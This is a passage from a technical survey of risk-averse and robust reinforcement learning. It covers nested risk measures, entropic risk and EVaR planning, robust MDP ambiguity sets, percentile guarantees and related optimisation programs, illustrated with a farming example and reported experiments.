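A nested measure can still be a reasonable objective in its own right. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) treats the choice between static and nested measures as a modelling decision. A static measure may let the agent enter a very dangerous state if it does so rarely enough, while a nested measure controls the risk at each step. The operator of a robot working near people may want the nested measure, even if it doesn't provide a percentile.

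### Learning a nested measure from samples

Estimating a nested measure from experience is harder than estimating a mean, because most risk measures are not linear in the transition probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, Ruszczyński and Zhang choose measures that avoid this difficulty. One is the expected worst value in a small batch of N randomly drawn next states. With N = 2, a loss of 1 with probability 0.1 scores −0.19. Because this measure is an expectation, a single batch gives an unbiased estimate.

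They combine this with function approximation for problems with too many states for a table. Each state and action has d features, and the risk of what follows is a weighted average of d unknown risk measures, with the features as weights. The algorithm then learns d numbers per step. Over K episodes of H steps, its total shortfall relative to the best policy is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

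d^(3/2) · H · N^(H−1) · √K.

The factor N^(H−1) comes from the nesting. With N = 2, this factor is 512 for ten steps and more than half a million for twenty. The experiments cover an assignment problem and a short bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The batch size N does not correspond to a tolerated probability α, so these measures give no percentile guarantee.

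Mortensen and Talebi study small discounted problems with a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. For nested CVaR, both their upper and lower bounds on the number of samples grow as 1/α², so lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 requires about 100 times as many samples. They also show that for some risk measures, no algorithm can learn reliably from samples. The worst case is one of these measures, because a disaster may be too rare to appear in any given dataset.

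For a nested ERM that uses the same β at every step, the required number of samples grows exponentially with β/(1 − γ). *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, proves that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. It has the same main title as the paper by Hau and colleagues.

### Planning with ERM

ERM has the tower property, so a step-by-step calculation can give the ERM of the whole return. Hau and colleagues turn this into a recursion, using the level βγᵗ that discounting requires:

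v*ₜ(s) = max over a of ERM_{βγᵗ}( r(s, a) + γ · v*ₜ₊₁(S′) ).

The farmer works backwards from the last step, picking the best action for each state at each step. No policy does better, even if it uses the full history or randomises. Randomising doesn't help because the ERM of a random choice between two actions is never higher than the ERM of the better one.

A problem without a fixed end would need infinitely many levels. But since βγᵗ shrinks towards 0, the ERM approaches the mean, and the farmer can use ordinary planning from some step T onwards. The resulting loss is at most βγ^(2T)Δ²/8, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, T = 34 keeps the loss below 0.01. Ignoring all rewards after step T would require a T about twice as large for similar accuracy.

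Because the level shrinks, the best action can change from season to season. Suppose the farmer from the two-crop farm chooses between the safe and the risky variety every season, forever. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the best policy is to plant the safe variety for four seasons and the risky one from then on. The policy switches because the objective gives little weight to losses far in the future. This objective is a poor fit if a disaster in year ten would be as serious as one today.

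Choosing β is also hard because its effect depends on the unit of money. At β = 0.05, the farmer would choose the risky variety when counting in thousands of dollars but the safe one when counting in hundreds.

### From ERM to EVaR

EVaR solves the problem of choosing β by optimising over it. Since EVaR is a maximum over β, and the farmer also maximises over policies, the order of the two doesn't matter:

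max over π of EVaR_α(G(π)) = sup over β > 0 of { max over π of ERM_β(G(π)) + (log α)/β }.

For each β, the inner problem is an ERM problem, which the farmer can solve backwards without adding anything to the state. The recursion that tracks the risk level for CVaR failed because it swapped a maximum and a minimum, but here both operations are maximisations, so they can be swapped safely. Petrik's slides have log(α) in the last term in one place and log(1 − α) in another. log(α) is correct when α is the tolerated probability of falling short, and log(1 − α) is correct when α is the confidence level.

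The objective in the search over β can have several peaks. In the example with a sure 0 and a gamble, it peaks at about −0.01 near β = 1.1, where the gamble is better. It then drops to −0.37 near β = 1.9, where the sure 0 becomes better, and rises towards 0 as β grows. A search that accepts only improvements could stop at the first peak.

Hau and colleagues therefore try a grid of values. They space the values of 1/β equally, δ/log(1/α) apart, where δ is the error the farmer accepts. ERM never rises with β, so between neighbouring grid points the objective can rise only through the term (log α)/β, which changes by δ. Below the smallest β on the grid, the ERM is within δ of the mean, and above the largest, the term (log α)/β is smaller than δ in size. The farmer solves one ERM problem per grid point and keeps the policy with the highest score. With a suitable grid and planning horizon, that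 policy's EVaR can be as close to the best possible as the farmer wants, and the computation takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/δ.

The number of grid points is about Δ² · log(1/α)/(8δ²). For returns with a range of Δ = 10, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, this is about 150 points, and halving δ quadruples the number.

On the two-crop farm at α = 0.25, this method picks the policy of always planting the safe variety, which has an EVaR of 2. That guarantee is valid and here equals the policy's VaR, but a farmer who takes the early crop into account can guarantee 10.

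The best ERM policy changes in a structured way as β varies. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for computing all the policies that are best for some β, which it calls the optimality front. The farmer can then evaluate the VaR of each policy on the front and pick the one with the highest. Apart from ties at a single β, the front on the two-crop farm contains two policies. Always planting the risky variety is best for β below about 0.072 and has a VaR of 5. Always planting the safe variety is best for larger β and has a VaR of 2. Choosing by VaR therefore raises the guarantee from 2 to 5, which is still half of what is possible with memory.

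### What the experiments show

Hau and colleagues tested the EVaR method at α = 0.1 on five small problems. They estimated the risk of each policy's return from 100,000 simulated runs. Each cell below gives the EVaR of the return, followed by its VaR. Higher is better for both.

| Problem | EVaR planning | Risk-neutral planning | Nested CVaR planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | −6.73 / −2.82 | −6.53 / −2.90 | −10.00 / −10.00 |
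| Gambler's ruin | 5.34 / 10.80 | 2.29 / 12.60 | −0.02 / 0.00 |
| Inventory 1 | 67.4 / 87.8 | 40.6 / 67.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Inventory 2 | 189 / 202 | 186 / 202 | 132 / 138 |
| River swim | 303 / 500 | 300 / 499 | 217 / 217 |

EVaR planning has the highest EVaR of the three methods in four of the problems. In machine replacement it scores slightly lower than risk-neutral planning, though the grid there allowed an error of 2. Nested CVaR does worst in every problem, and in the first inventory problem even its average return is 0.

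Hau and colleagues say that EVaR planning also outperforms the alternatives on VaR, but the evidence for this is less clear. Its VaR is much higher than that of risk-neutral planning, which maximizes the average return, in the first inventory problem and about the same in three others. In gambler's ruin, where a player bets on a favourable game until going broke or reaching a target, risk-neutral planning has a VaR of 12.6, against 10.8 for EVaR planning. A farmer who cares only about the percentile should therefore compare the VaRs of the risk-neutral and EVaR policies before choosing.

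The EVaR can also greatly understate what a policy guarantees. In river swim it is 303, while the same policy's VaR is 500.

The time-dependent level also matters in practice. When Hau and colleagues kept β constant over time, the EVaR in river swim dropped from 303 to 217. The full method took 1 to 6.4 seconds per problem, typically for 20 to 50 values of β, while the CVaR method that tracks the risk level took 15 seconds to 13 minutes. The CVaR method achieved a higher CVaR than the full method in gambler's ruin (8.27 against 7.87) but a lower one in the other four problems.

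### Problems without discounting

Many tasks end on their own, so discounting isn't needed to keep the return finite. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) study the undiscounted total reward when every policy eventually reaches an end state. Without discounting, the level β stays the same at every step, so the policy no longer becomes less cautious over time. They prove that a stationary, deterministic policy is optimal for EVaR, and also for ERM whenever the best ERM is finite. Their results allow both positive and negative rewards, whereas earlier work on similar objectives required all rewards to have the same sign.

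Their method replaces each value with W(s), the mean of exp(−β × the remaining total reward). A low W corresponds to a high ERM, and

W(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(−βr) · W(s′),

where r is the reward for the move to s′ and W is 1 at the end state. The sum is linear in W, so the farmer can solve the equation by linear programming or by versions of value iteration and policy iteration. For EVaR, a grid over β works as before.

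The ERM can still be minus infinity if β is too large. In the outbreak that continues each day with probability 0.9, W is finite only if 0.9 · exp(β) is below 1, so β must be below about 0.105. EVaR stays finite because it can use a smaller β. At α = 0.1, the VaR is −22, the CVaR is about −31.8, and the EVaR is about −46.9, while the nested CVaR is minus infinity.

The outbreak also shows why, in measuring risk, a discount factor cannot replace the chance that a process ends, although the two are interchangeable in ordinary planning. A cost of 1 a day forever, discounted at γ = 0.9, totals 10, which is also the outbreak's average cost. But the discounted total is always 10, so every risk measure gives −10. Su and colleagues show that the difference can be arbitrarily large and can change which policy is best.

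In their example of EVaR policies, a gambler wins each even-money bet with probability 0.68, can quit at any time and must stop on reaching a capital of 7. At α = 0.2 the gambler always quits immediately. At α = 0.4 the gambler bets 1 at a time and quits when only 1 is left, to avoid ever going broke. At α = 0.9 the bets are larger, and the gambler sometimes loses everything. Each policy is stationary, so a short list with one bet for each amount of capital describes it completely.

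### Luck and model uncertainty together

*RASR* (2022) extends this approach to a farmer who is also unsure of the transition probabilities. It applies ERM or EVaR to the return under both luck and model uncertainty, instead of averaging over luck first. If the model is redrawn independently at every step, the farmer can treat uncertainty about it as another source of luck and run the ERM recursion on the average model. If the model stays fixed, the average model gives the wrong probabilities for long runs, as it did for the fertile field, and the farmer may underestimate the risk.

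## Does planning for the worst plausible model give a percentile guarantee?

Planning for the worst plausible model does give a percentile guarantee for the epistemic form of the criterion, but the guarantee is often much lower than necessary. In robust planning, the farmer collects the plausible models in an ambiguity set and looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the worst of them. If the set is large enough, that worst-case return is a percentile guarantee. Dynamic programming finds this policy efficiently for sets of a suitable shape, although maximising the percentile itself is NP-hard.

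### From a set of models to a guarantee

Suppose an ambiguity set 𝒫 contains the true model P* with probability at least 1 − α. A policy's worst-case return is its lowest expected return over all models in 𝒫. Whenever P* is in the set, the policy's true expected return is one of the numbers that this minimum runs over, so it cannot be below the worst case. It follows that

Pr( ρ(π, P*) ≥ min over P in 𝒫 of ρ(π, P) ) ≥ 1 − α.

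Whether the set contains P* does not depend on the policy, so the bound holds for all policies at once. The farmer can therefore compare any number of policies on the same data and keep the best one. Petrik and Russell prove both a frequentist and a Bayesian version.

Having the true model in the set of plausible models is sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary. In an example adapted from Lobo and colleagues, with their rewards multiplied by 40, a crop ripens early or late, for a reward of 10 either way, or fails, for a reward of −40. The posterior over the three probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1). If the crop fails with probability q, its expected value is 10 − 50q. Under the posterior, q averages 0.048 and is at most 0.077 with probability 80%, so the expected value averages 7.6 and its VaR at α = 0.2 is 6.1.

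Suppose the ambiguity set contains only the model with q = 0.077. This set almost certainly doesn't contain the true model, but its worst case, 6.1, is a valid guarantee at α = 0.2 and the best one possible. For the guarantee to hold, the set only has to contain some model that is bad enough. A set that must also contain the true model is usually much larger, and its worst case is lower than the guarantee requires.

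### Why the shape of the set matters

In the most common kind of ambiguity set, each state and action has its own set 𝒫(s, a) of plausible distributions over next states, and any combination of choices from these sets is a plausible model. Researchers call such a set SA-rectangular. The robust Bellman equation is then

v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of { r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′) · v(s′) }.

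Planning for the worst plausible model is like playing against an opponent who picks the transition probabilities from 𝒫(s, a). A typical 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution within an L1 distance ψ of an estimate, where the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The opponent's best move is to shift ψ/2 of probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. If the next states are worth 10, 5 and −1 with estimated probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 5.3. With ψ = 0.2, the opponent shifts 0.1 from the state worth 10 to the one worth −1, and the average drops to 4.2.

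Working backwards is valid here because the opponent's choice in one state doesn't limit the choices elsewhere, so whatever happened earlier, the opponent does best by making every state as bad as possible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, compares the ambiguity set to the set of policies in an ordinary MDP, where the farmer also chooses separately in each state. It suggests checking that no unknown parameter affects the transitions out of more than one state. It also shows that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that makes these problems tractable.

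Many real problems fail this check. If a pesticide is weaker than expected, it is probably weaker against both small and large pest populations. When states are linked like this, a model that is worse for the farmer in one state may be better in another. Which model is worst overall depends on how often the farmer visits each state, which depends on the policy. Petrik notes that even a single limit on the total error across all states rules out a value function and makes the problem NP-hard.

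The spraying example shows why the problem is hard. Suppose the ambiguity set contains one model for each strain of the pest. The farmer can guarantee a return of 1 only if some schedule kills every strain, and deciding whether one exists is the satisfiability problem. The farmer could make the set rectangular by letting the opponent switch strains every week. Planning would then be easy, but the guarantee would be 0 unless some single decision kills every strain, because the opponent could always pick a strain that survives.

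A less pessimistic option is an S-rectangular set, which separates the states but allows links between the actions within a state. The opponent now chooses the distributions for all actions together, before seeing which action the farmer takes:

v(s) = max over d of min over p in 𝒫(s) of Σ d(a) · { r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | a) · v(s′) },

where d(a) is the probability that the farmer takes action a. Recall the two pesticides of which exactly one works, with a reward of 1 per success and γ = 0.9. An SA-rectangular set lets the opponent make both of them fail, so it guarantees 0. An S-rectangular set can require their success probabilities to add up to 1, and the farmer then guarantees 5 by tossing a coin every season. The true figure was 9.5, for a farmer who remembers the first result. The S-rectangular set doesn't reach it because it also includes a model in which each pesticide works half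 the time, and in that model the first result says nothing about the next season.

*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) confirms that the optimal policies for such sets may all be randomised. The paper covers sets that limit the sum of the errors over all actions in a state, for many ways of measuring error. It reduces each robust Bellman update to much simpler projection problems, which involve finding the nearest distribution that meets a given condition.

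Speed matters because value iteration repeats the inner minimisation many times. Petrik timed the update on an inventory problem with 200 states and 200 actions. An ordinary Bellman update took 0.04 seconds. With a standard linear programming solver, the robust update took 1.1 minutes for an SA-rectangular set and 16.7 minutes for an S-rectangular one. Specialised algorithms cut these times to 0.6 and 0.7 seconds. Petrik also warns that naive policy iteration may loop forever on robust problems, although value iteration always converges.

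### What the guarantee costs

The traditional way to build the set uses a concentration inequality, a bound on sampling error that holds whatever the true probabilities are. With n observed transitions for a state and action, S states and A actions in total, Petrik and Russell give the radius

ψ = √( (2/n) · log( S · A · 2^S / α ) ).

The bound includes the factor S · A because it must hold for every state and action at once, and the factor 2^S because it must cover errors in the probability of every possible set of next states.

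For 10 states, 5 actions, 100 samples per state-action pair and α = 0.05, the radius is 0.53. The largest possible L1 distance between two distributions is 2, so this is about a quarter of the radius that would allow every distribution. The opponent can move 26% of the probability to the worst state at every step. If a crop never failed in 100 recorded seasons, the farmer would still have to plan for a 26% chance of failure each season. With a failure rate that high, the probability of 100 seasons without a failure is below one in ten trillion.

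Reducing the radius to 0.1 takes about 2,800 samples per pair, or 138,000 in total. With 100 states and 100 samples per pair, the radius is 1.25. If the farmer knows in advance how the states rank from best to worst, a bound without the 2^S factor is enough, and the radius is 0.43 for 10 states and 0.53 for 100. In their experiments, Petrik and Russell also shrink the sets by treating transitions that never appear in the data as impossible. This helps when most transitions are impossible, but it removes the protection against a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

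Dividing α among the states also weakens the guarantee. In the two-pest example, splitting α = 0.15 equally gave a guarantee of 0 instead of 5, because the farmer has to assume that the pesticide fails against both pests.

An uneven split fixes this case. If the farmer allots 0.1 to pest A, which covers the 10% chance of failure there, and 0.05 to pest B, pest A is worth 10 and pest B is worth 0. This gives the correct answer of 5. In general, though, the farmer has to search for a good split, and even the best one can be poor. Suppose 100 pests each attack in 1% of seasons, and the farmer's uncertainty about the harvest under each pest is independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The errors largely cancel in the average harvest, whose standard deviation is 0.1, so at α = 0.05 the true guarantee is 0.16 below the mean. The best split, which gives each pest an equal level of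 0.0005, yields a guarantee 3.29 below the mean.

The deduction is 20 times too large. The stricter level accounts for only a factor of 2, because a normal distribution's percentiles move outward slowly as the tail probability shrinks. The remaining factor of 10 arises because the rectangular set allows all 100 estimates to be too optimistic at once.

### Fitting the set to the data and the values

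A Bayesian farmer can replace the concentration inequality with a credible region, a set that contains the true model with the required posterior probability. Petrik and Russell centre the region for each state and action on the posterior mean. They then draw many models from the posterior, sort them by distance from the centre and choose the smallest radius that excludes at most a fraction α/(S · A) of them. This works for any prior one can sample from.

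Credible regions can still be far too large. In the crop example at α = 0.2, Lobo and colleagues find a radius of 0.277. The opponent can therefore raise the probability of crop failure by 0.139, to 0.186, which reduces the guarantee to 0.7, while the best possible guarantee is 6.1. Most of this radius reflects uncertainty about whether the crop ripens early or late, which makes no difference to the farmer, but an L1 limit lets the opponent use all of it to make crop failure more likely.

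Behzadian and colleagues therefore change the shape of the set. They weight each next state in the distance and optimise these weights together with the policy, so that errors with little effect on the return add little to the distance. In the crop example, putting almost all the weight on the probability of failure would raise the guarantee to about 5.4. The guarantee stays below 6.1 because the set also has to exclude some models in which the crop fails less often than expected, and excluding those doesn't help the farmer.

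Petrik and Russell drop the requirement that the set contain the true model. They observe that a credible region protects against errors for every possible value function, while the guarantee needs protection only for the one the robust plan uses. In the Bayesian setting, the data and the prior determine this value function, so it isn't random. For a known value function v, let g be the level that the average next value Σ p(s′) · v(s′) falls below with posterior probability at most α/(S · A). The ambiguity set is safe for v if it contains a distribution whose average is g or lower, as the set with one crop model did.

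The difficulty is that the value function depends on the set and the set depends on the value function. Their algorithm, RSVF, alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess of the value function.
2. For each state and action, find the smallest L1 set that is safe for all value functions collected so far.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these sets.
4. If the sets are also safe for the new value function, stop. Otherwise, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

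If the algorithm stops, the resulting policy and return satisfy the percentile guarantee. It may not stop, in which case the farmer can fall back on credible regions for the states and actions that still fail the test.

Petrik and Russell first tested the methods on a single transition to five states with known values from 1 to 5, using 200 simulated datasets for each sample size. They set α = 0.05, which allows a bound to exceed the true value in up to 5% of cases. The bounds from concentration inequalities and credible regions never exceeded it, while RSVF's bound did in about 5% of cases. On two complete MDPs, river swim and a model of population growth, RSVF again gave tighter bounds than the other methods. But none of the robust methods violated its guarantee on these problems, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary.

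### Taking the percentile in every state

Lobo and colleagues do without an explicit set. Their VaR Bellman operator, whose convergence came up earlier, replaces the inner minimum with a percentile over the posterior:

v(s) = max over a of VaR_{α/S}( r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ).

The level in each state is α divided by the number of states, so for 50 states and α = 0.05 it is 0.001. Dividing by the number of actions as well is unnecessary, because the proof concerns only the action the policy takes in each state. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline RL*, a poster on the same method by Lobo, Cousins and colleagues, uses the stricter level α/(2 · S · A).

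To prove this, let v̂ be the solution of the equation and π̂ its policy. For each state s, the probability that the one-step value under the true model is below v̂(s) is at most α/S. Adding these probabilities over the S states shows that the probability of this happening in any state is at most α, even if the uncertainty in different states is correlated.

In the remaining cases, one ordinary Bellman update of v̂ under the true model does not lower any state's value. Because the update is monotone, repeating it never lowers any value, and the values converge to the true values of π̂. The true value of π̂ is therefore at least v̂ in every state. This is stronger than the percentile criterion requires, since the farmer only needs a guarantee at the start of the season.

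To apply the operator, the farmer draws a few thousand models from the posterior, computes each action's one-step value under every model and takes the required percentile of those values. At a level of 0.001, only one model in 1,000 falls below the percentile on average, so a reliable estimate needs many more than 1,000 samples. If the posterior is approximately normal, the farmer can instead calculate the percentile as the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

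Lobo and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to solving a robust MDP. In each state, the implied ambiguity set (the VaR set) contains all distributions for which the average next value is at or above the percentile. This set has a single flat boundary, which limits only the average next value. A credible region has to extend in all directions, and with plenty of data it is wider than the VaR set in at least one direction, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of states. When both use a level of 0.05, the factor is at least 2.5 for 10 states and 6.7 for 100.

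The implied set is still SA-rectangular, however, so the operator doesn't let errors in different states cancel. In the example with 100 pests, its deduction is again 20 times too large. More data reduces the loss. For a posterior that becomes normal as the amount of data N grows, the guarantee is below the best possible one by at most roughly

2 · z · σ / ( (1 − γ) · √N ),

where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the level α/S and σ measures the uncertainty of the one-step values. Four times as much data halves this bound.

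Lobo and colleagues ran experiments on river swim (5 states and 2 actions), an inventory problem (30 states and 30 actions) and two versions of a pest population model (50 states and 5 actions) with different numbers of posterior samples. They computed policies from one set of sampled models and evaluated them on another. The table gives the 5th percentile of the expected return across the test models, where higher is better.

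| Method | River swim | Inventory | Population, small version | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR operator | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| VaR operator, normal formula | 67.3 | 453 | −4,006 | −4,570 |
| Credible region, L1 | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Credible region, weighted L1 | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Concentration inequality | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

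The other three baselines were credible regions based on the largest single error, with and without weights, and an optimised concentration bound. None of them beat the VaR operator in any column. The operator's clearest advantage over the credible regions is in the two population problems. Its lead in river swim means little because its 95% confidence interval is ±5.1. In the inventory problem, the weighted L1 regions of Behzadian and colleagues perform almost as well.

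The soft-robust method maximises the average return across models and offers no percentile guarantee, but it came first in the inventory problem. At α = 0.3, it also beat the VaR operator in river swim and the population problem. A farmer who tolerates a fairly high risk may therefore do better by planning for the average and checking the percentile afterwards. The test models came from the same posterior as the training models, so the experiments did not test what happens when the prior is wrong.

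### Sets that link the states

The remaining slack comes largely from rectangularity. In the two-pest example, a set that allows the pesticide to fail against at most one pest contains the true model with probability 0.99 and guarantees 5. This set isn't rectangular, because a failure against one pest rules out a failure against the other.

Some linked sets remain tractable. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu limited how often the parameters can deviate from their estimates, and they built on this work with k-rectangular sets (2016). In the r-rectangular sets of Goyal and Grand-Clément (2023), a few underlying factors determine all the transition probabilities, and the opponent chooses each factor separately.

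Neither covers every case. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that when transition probabilities depend on shared hidden factors, the resulting set is in general not even r-rectangular. The strength of a pesticide could be such a factor, since it affects every state in which the farmer sprays. The paper doesn't restrict the shape of the set, but it assumes weak communication, which means roughly that the farmer can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Its objective is the long-run average reward per step, so a poor start doesn't matter as long as the farmer recovers. That objective doesn't suit a farmer who discounts future harvests or who may not survive a bad first year.

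Lobo and colleagues say the missing correlations are the main limitation of their method, and they consider it infeasible to build a tractable VaR operator that includes them. They suggest replacing VaR with CVaR, which is easier to optimise and never exceeds VaR. But Benyamine and colleagues' theorems also apply to CVaR, so a recursion over the ordinary states could again give only a bound.

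## When can the whole problem be solved as one optimisation program?

Errors in different states partly cancel, but a recursion over states does not account for this. The farmer can instead write the whole problem as a single optimisation program, with variables, constraints and an objective, and run a general-purpose solver on it. This works well if only the rewards are uncertain. If the transition probabilities are uncertain, the solver can still find exact answers, but usually only for small problems.

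### Counting visits instead of valuing states

The variables of the program describe how often the farmer does what. The occupancy measure u(s, a) of a policy is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. With γ = 0.9 and no fixed end, all the occupancies together add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The expected return is then a simple sum over states and actions:

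ρ = Σ u(s, a) · r(s, a).

If the farmer knows the transition probabilities, a list of nonnegative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when every state s′ satisfies

Σ u(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · u(s, a).

The left side adds up the visits to s′ over all actions. The right side adds the probability p₀(s′) of starting in s′ to the discounted arrivals from all states and actions. For the fertile field with a survival probability of 1/2, this is the equation solved earlier, which gave an occupancy of 1.82.

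The objective and the constraints are linear in u, so planning in an ordinary MDP is a linear program with one variable per state and action. Dividing each u(s, a) in the solution by the total for its state gives the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. At least one optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible region, and the corners correspond to policies that don't randomise.

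The return of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, because the occupancies depend on the transition probabilities but not on the rewards. This is why the fertile field with a fixed but unknown survival probability was worth 2.56 on average, but only 1.82 under the average model.

### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose the farmer knows the transition probabilities but is unsure of the rewards, and the uncertainty is normal with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. A weighted sum of normal quantities is normal, so the expected return of a policy is normal too, and its percentile has a formula. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, use this to write the percentile criterion as

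maximise μᵀu − z · √(uᵀΣu),

subject to the same constraints on u. Here z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. The square root is the standard deviation of the expected return. This is a second-order cone program, a linear program extended with limits on the length of a vector, and solvers handle it in polynomial time as long as α is at most 0.5.

A farmer chooses between two crop varieties. The farmer does not know the average profit of either, and has independent normal beliefs about the two, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. At α = 0.05, either variety alone guarantees 1 − 1.645 = −0.645. If the farmer plants each variety half of the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation falls to √(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.707, so the guarantee rises to 1 − 1.645 × 0.707 = −0.163.

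The best policy is therefore randomised, for the same reason that investors diversify. Randomising helps less when the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two profits, the even mix guarantees −0.425, and with a correlation of 1 it has no advantage. The farmer also has to keep mixing, by tossing a coin every season or splitting the field. A farmer who tosses a coin once and plants the chosen variety every season has a 12% chance of ending up with one whose average profit is below −0.163.

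The program handles correlations between states through Σ, so it does not need a rectangular set. In the earlier example of 100 pests, it deducts the correct amount from the mean, 0.16, while robust planning with a rectangular set deducts 3.29.

Petrik gives a program of the same form that maximises the worst-case return over all reward vectors within a distance ψ of an estimate. Its objective is the return under the estimate minus ψ times a norm of u. If the distance takes the covariance into account, setting ψ = 1.645 gives the cone program. A set of this radius usually doesn't contain the true rewards. For 100 independent rewards, a 95% credible region would need a radius of about 11.2, which would make the subtracted term 6.8 times as large for any given policy.

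The cone program assumes that rewards are normally distributed. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) covers rewards whose distribution the farmer knows only in part. It shows that if rewards can take any value, the problem is still a second-order cone program for some sets of plausible distributions, such as those defined by moments. For sets based on the Wasserstein distance, the problem also needs integer variables, which make it much harder to solve. If the farmer knows only the mean and covariance, Cantelli's inequality replaces 1.645 with √((1 − α)/α), or 4.36, and the even mix then guarantees only −2.08.

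The farmer in these programs also doesn't learn from harvests. If each harvest gives information about a variety's average profit, a policy that reacts to past harvests can do better than any fixed mix.

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

For other distributions, maximising the VaR is NP-hard even if only the rewards are uncertain, but maximising CVaR is not. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, draw N reward functions r₁, …, r_N from the posterior and solve

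maximise z − (1/(αN)) · Σ dᵢ,

subject to dᵢ ≥ z − Σ u(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a) and dᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and the usual constraints on u.

The variable dᵢ is the amount by which the expected return under reward function i falls short of z. At the optimum, the objective is the CVaR formula from the start, applied to the N sampled returns. Every constraint is linear, so the program adds only N + 1 variables to the ordinary one. (The standard form in the appendix by Brown and colleagues has a plus sign in front of the shortfalls. It should be a minus, because otherwise the objective could grow without limit.)

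The aleatory CVaR problem was harder because mixing two policies mixes their return distributions. Here, mixing averages the policies' returns under each reward function, so one policy's good results can offset the other's bad ones. With the two varieties, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is −1.06 for either one alone and −0.46 for the even mix.

Brown and colleagues use the program for imitation learning, where an agent learns a task from demonstrations instead of a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the demonstrator's reward function, but many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations. A Bayesian version assigns higher probability to reward functions under which the demonstrated actions have high values compared with the alternatives. The agent can then plan for the whole posterior instead of a single guess. The objective is a weighted average of the mean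 and the CVaR, so the user can choose how cautious the agent is.

The first test uses no demonstrations, only a prior over costs. A machine passes through four states as it ages, and in each state the operator can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but the cost has a long tail that grows with the machine's age. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and α = 0.01, the policy that maximises the mean never replaces parts. The policy that maximises CVaR always replaces them in the oldest state and replaces them with some probability in the middle two. Policies between these two give up a little expected return for a large improvement in CVaR. At this α, CVaR depends on only the worst 20 of the 2,000 samples.

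In the second test, an agent crosses a grid of white and red cells after seeing one demonstration, which stayed on white cells. The demonstration doesn't reveal how bad the red cells are. At α = 0.05, the policy that maximises the CVaR of the return takes a shortcut through one red cell, because the white cells may be bad too and the detour is long. Brown and colleagues also maximised the CVaR of the difference between the agent's return and the demonstrator's. The resulting policy avoids red cells completely, because entering one risks a much lower return than the demonstrator's.

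They compared these policies with those from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is risk-neutral, and LPAL, which plans for the worst reward function regardless of how well it fits the demonstration. Their method achieved a higher mean and a higher CVaR of the difference from the demonstrator than either. But they evaluated all the policies on the posterior, so the test does not show what happens when the posterior is wrong.

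The linear program itself is fast, taking an average of 119 seconds for a grid with 3,600 states on a laptop with a free solver. Brown and colleagues compare this with the two hours reported for the CVaR method that tracks the risk level, on a grid of similar size, though that method addresses chance outcomes rather than uncertain rewards. Sampling the posterior may be the slow part, because the usual method solves an MDP for every candidate reward function. Brown and colleagues leave neural-network versions for larger problems to later work.

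### Letting some models fall short

When the transition probabilities are uncertain, each sampled model has its own occupancy measure, and the same policy must produce all of them. Enforcing this condition requires multiplying the probability of an action by the number of visits to a state. Both are variables, so the program is no longer linear or convex.

Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, avoid the products by using integer variables and state values. The variable πₜ(s, a) is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s at step t, and 0 otherwise. Each model i also has its own values vₜⁱ(s). For the percentile criterion with N equally likely models, the farmer can add a variable bᵢ that is 1 if model i may fall short of the guarantee y. The program is then to maximise y subject to

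- Σ πₜ(s, a) = 1 for every state and step, where the sum runs over actions,
- vₜⁱ(s) ≤ rⁱ(s, a) + γ · Σ Pⁱ(s′ | s, a) · vₜ₊₁ⁱ(s′) + M · (1 − πₜ(s, a)) for every model, state, action and step,
- y ≤ Σ p₀(s) · v₀ⁱ(s) + M · bᵢ for every model, and
- Σ bᵢ ≤ αN,

with all values after the last step equal to 0 and M a very large constant. For an action that the policy takes, the M term in the second line is 0, so the value can't exceed what the action earns under model i. For every other action, M makes the constraint irrelevant. The third line works the same way: y has to be at most the return under every model except those with bᵢ = 1.

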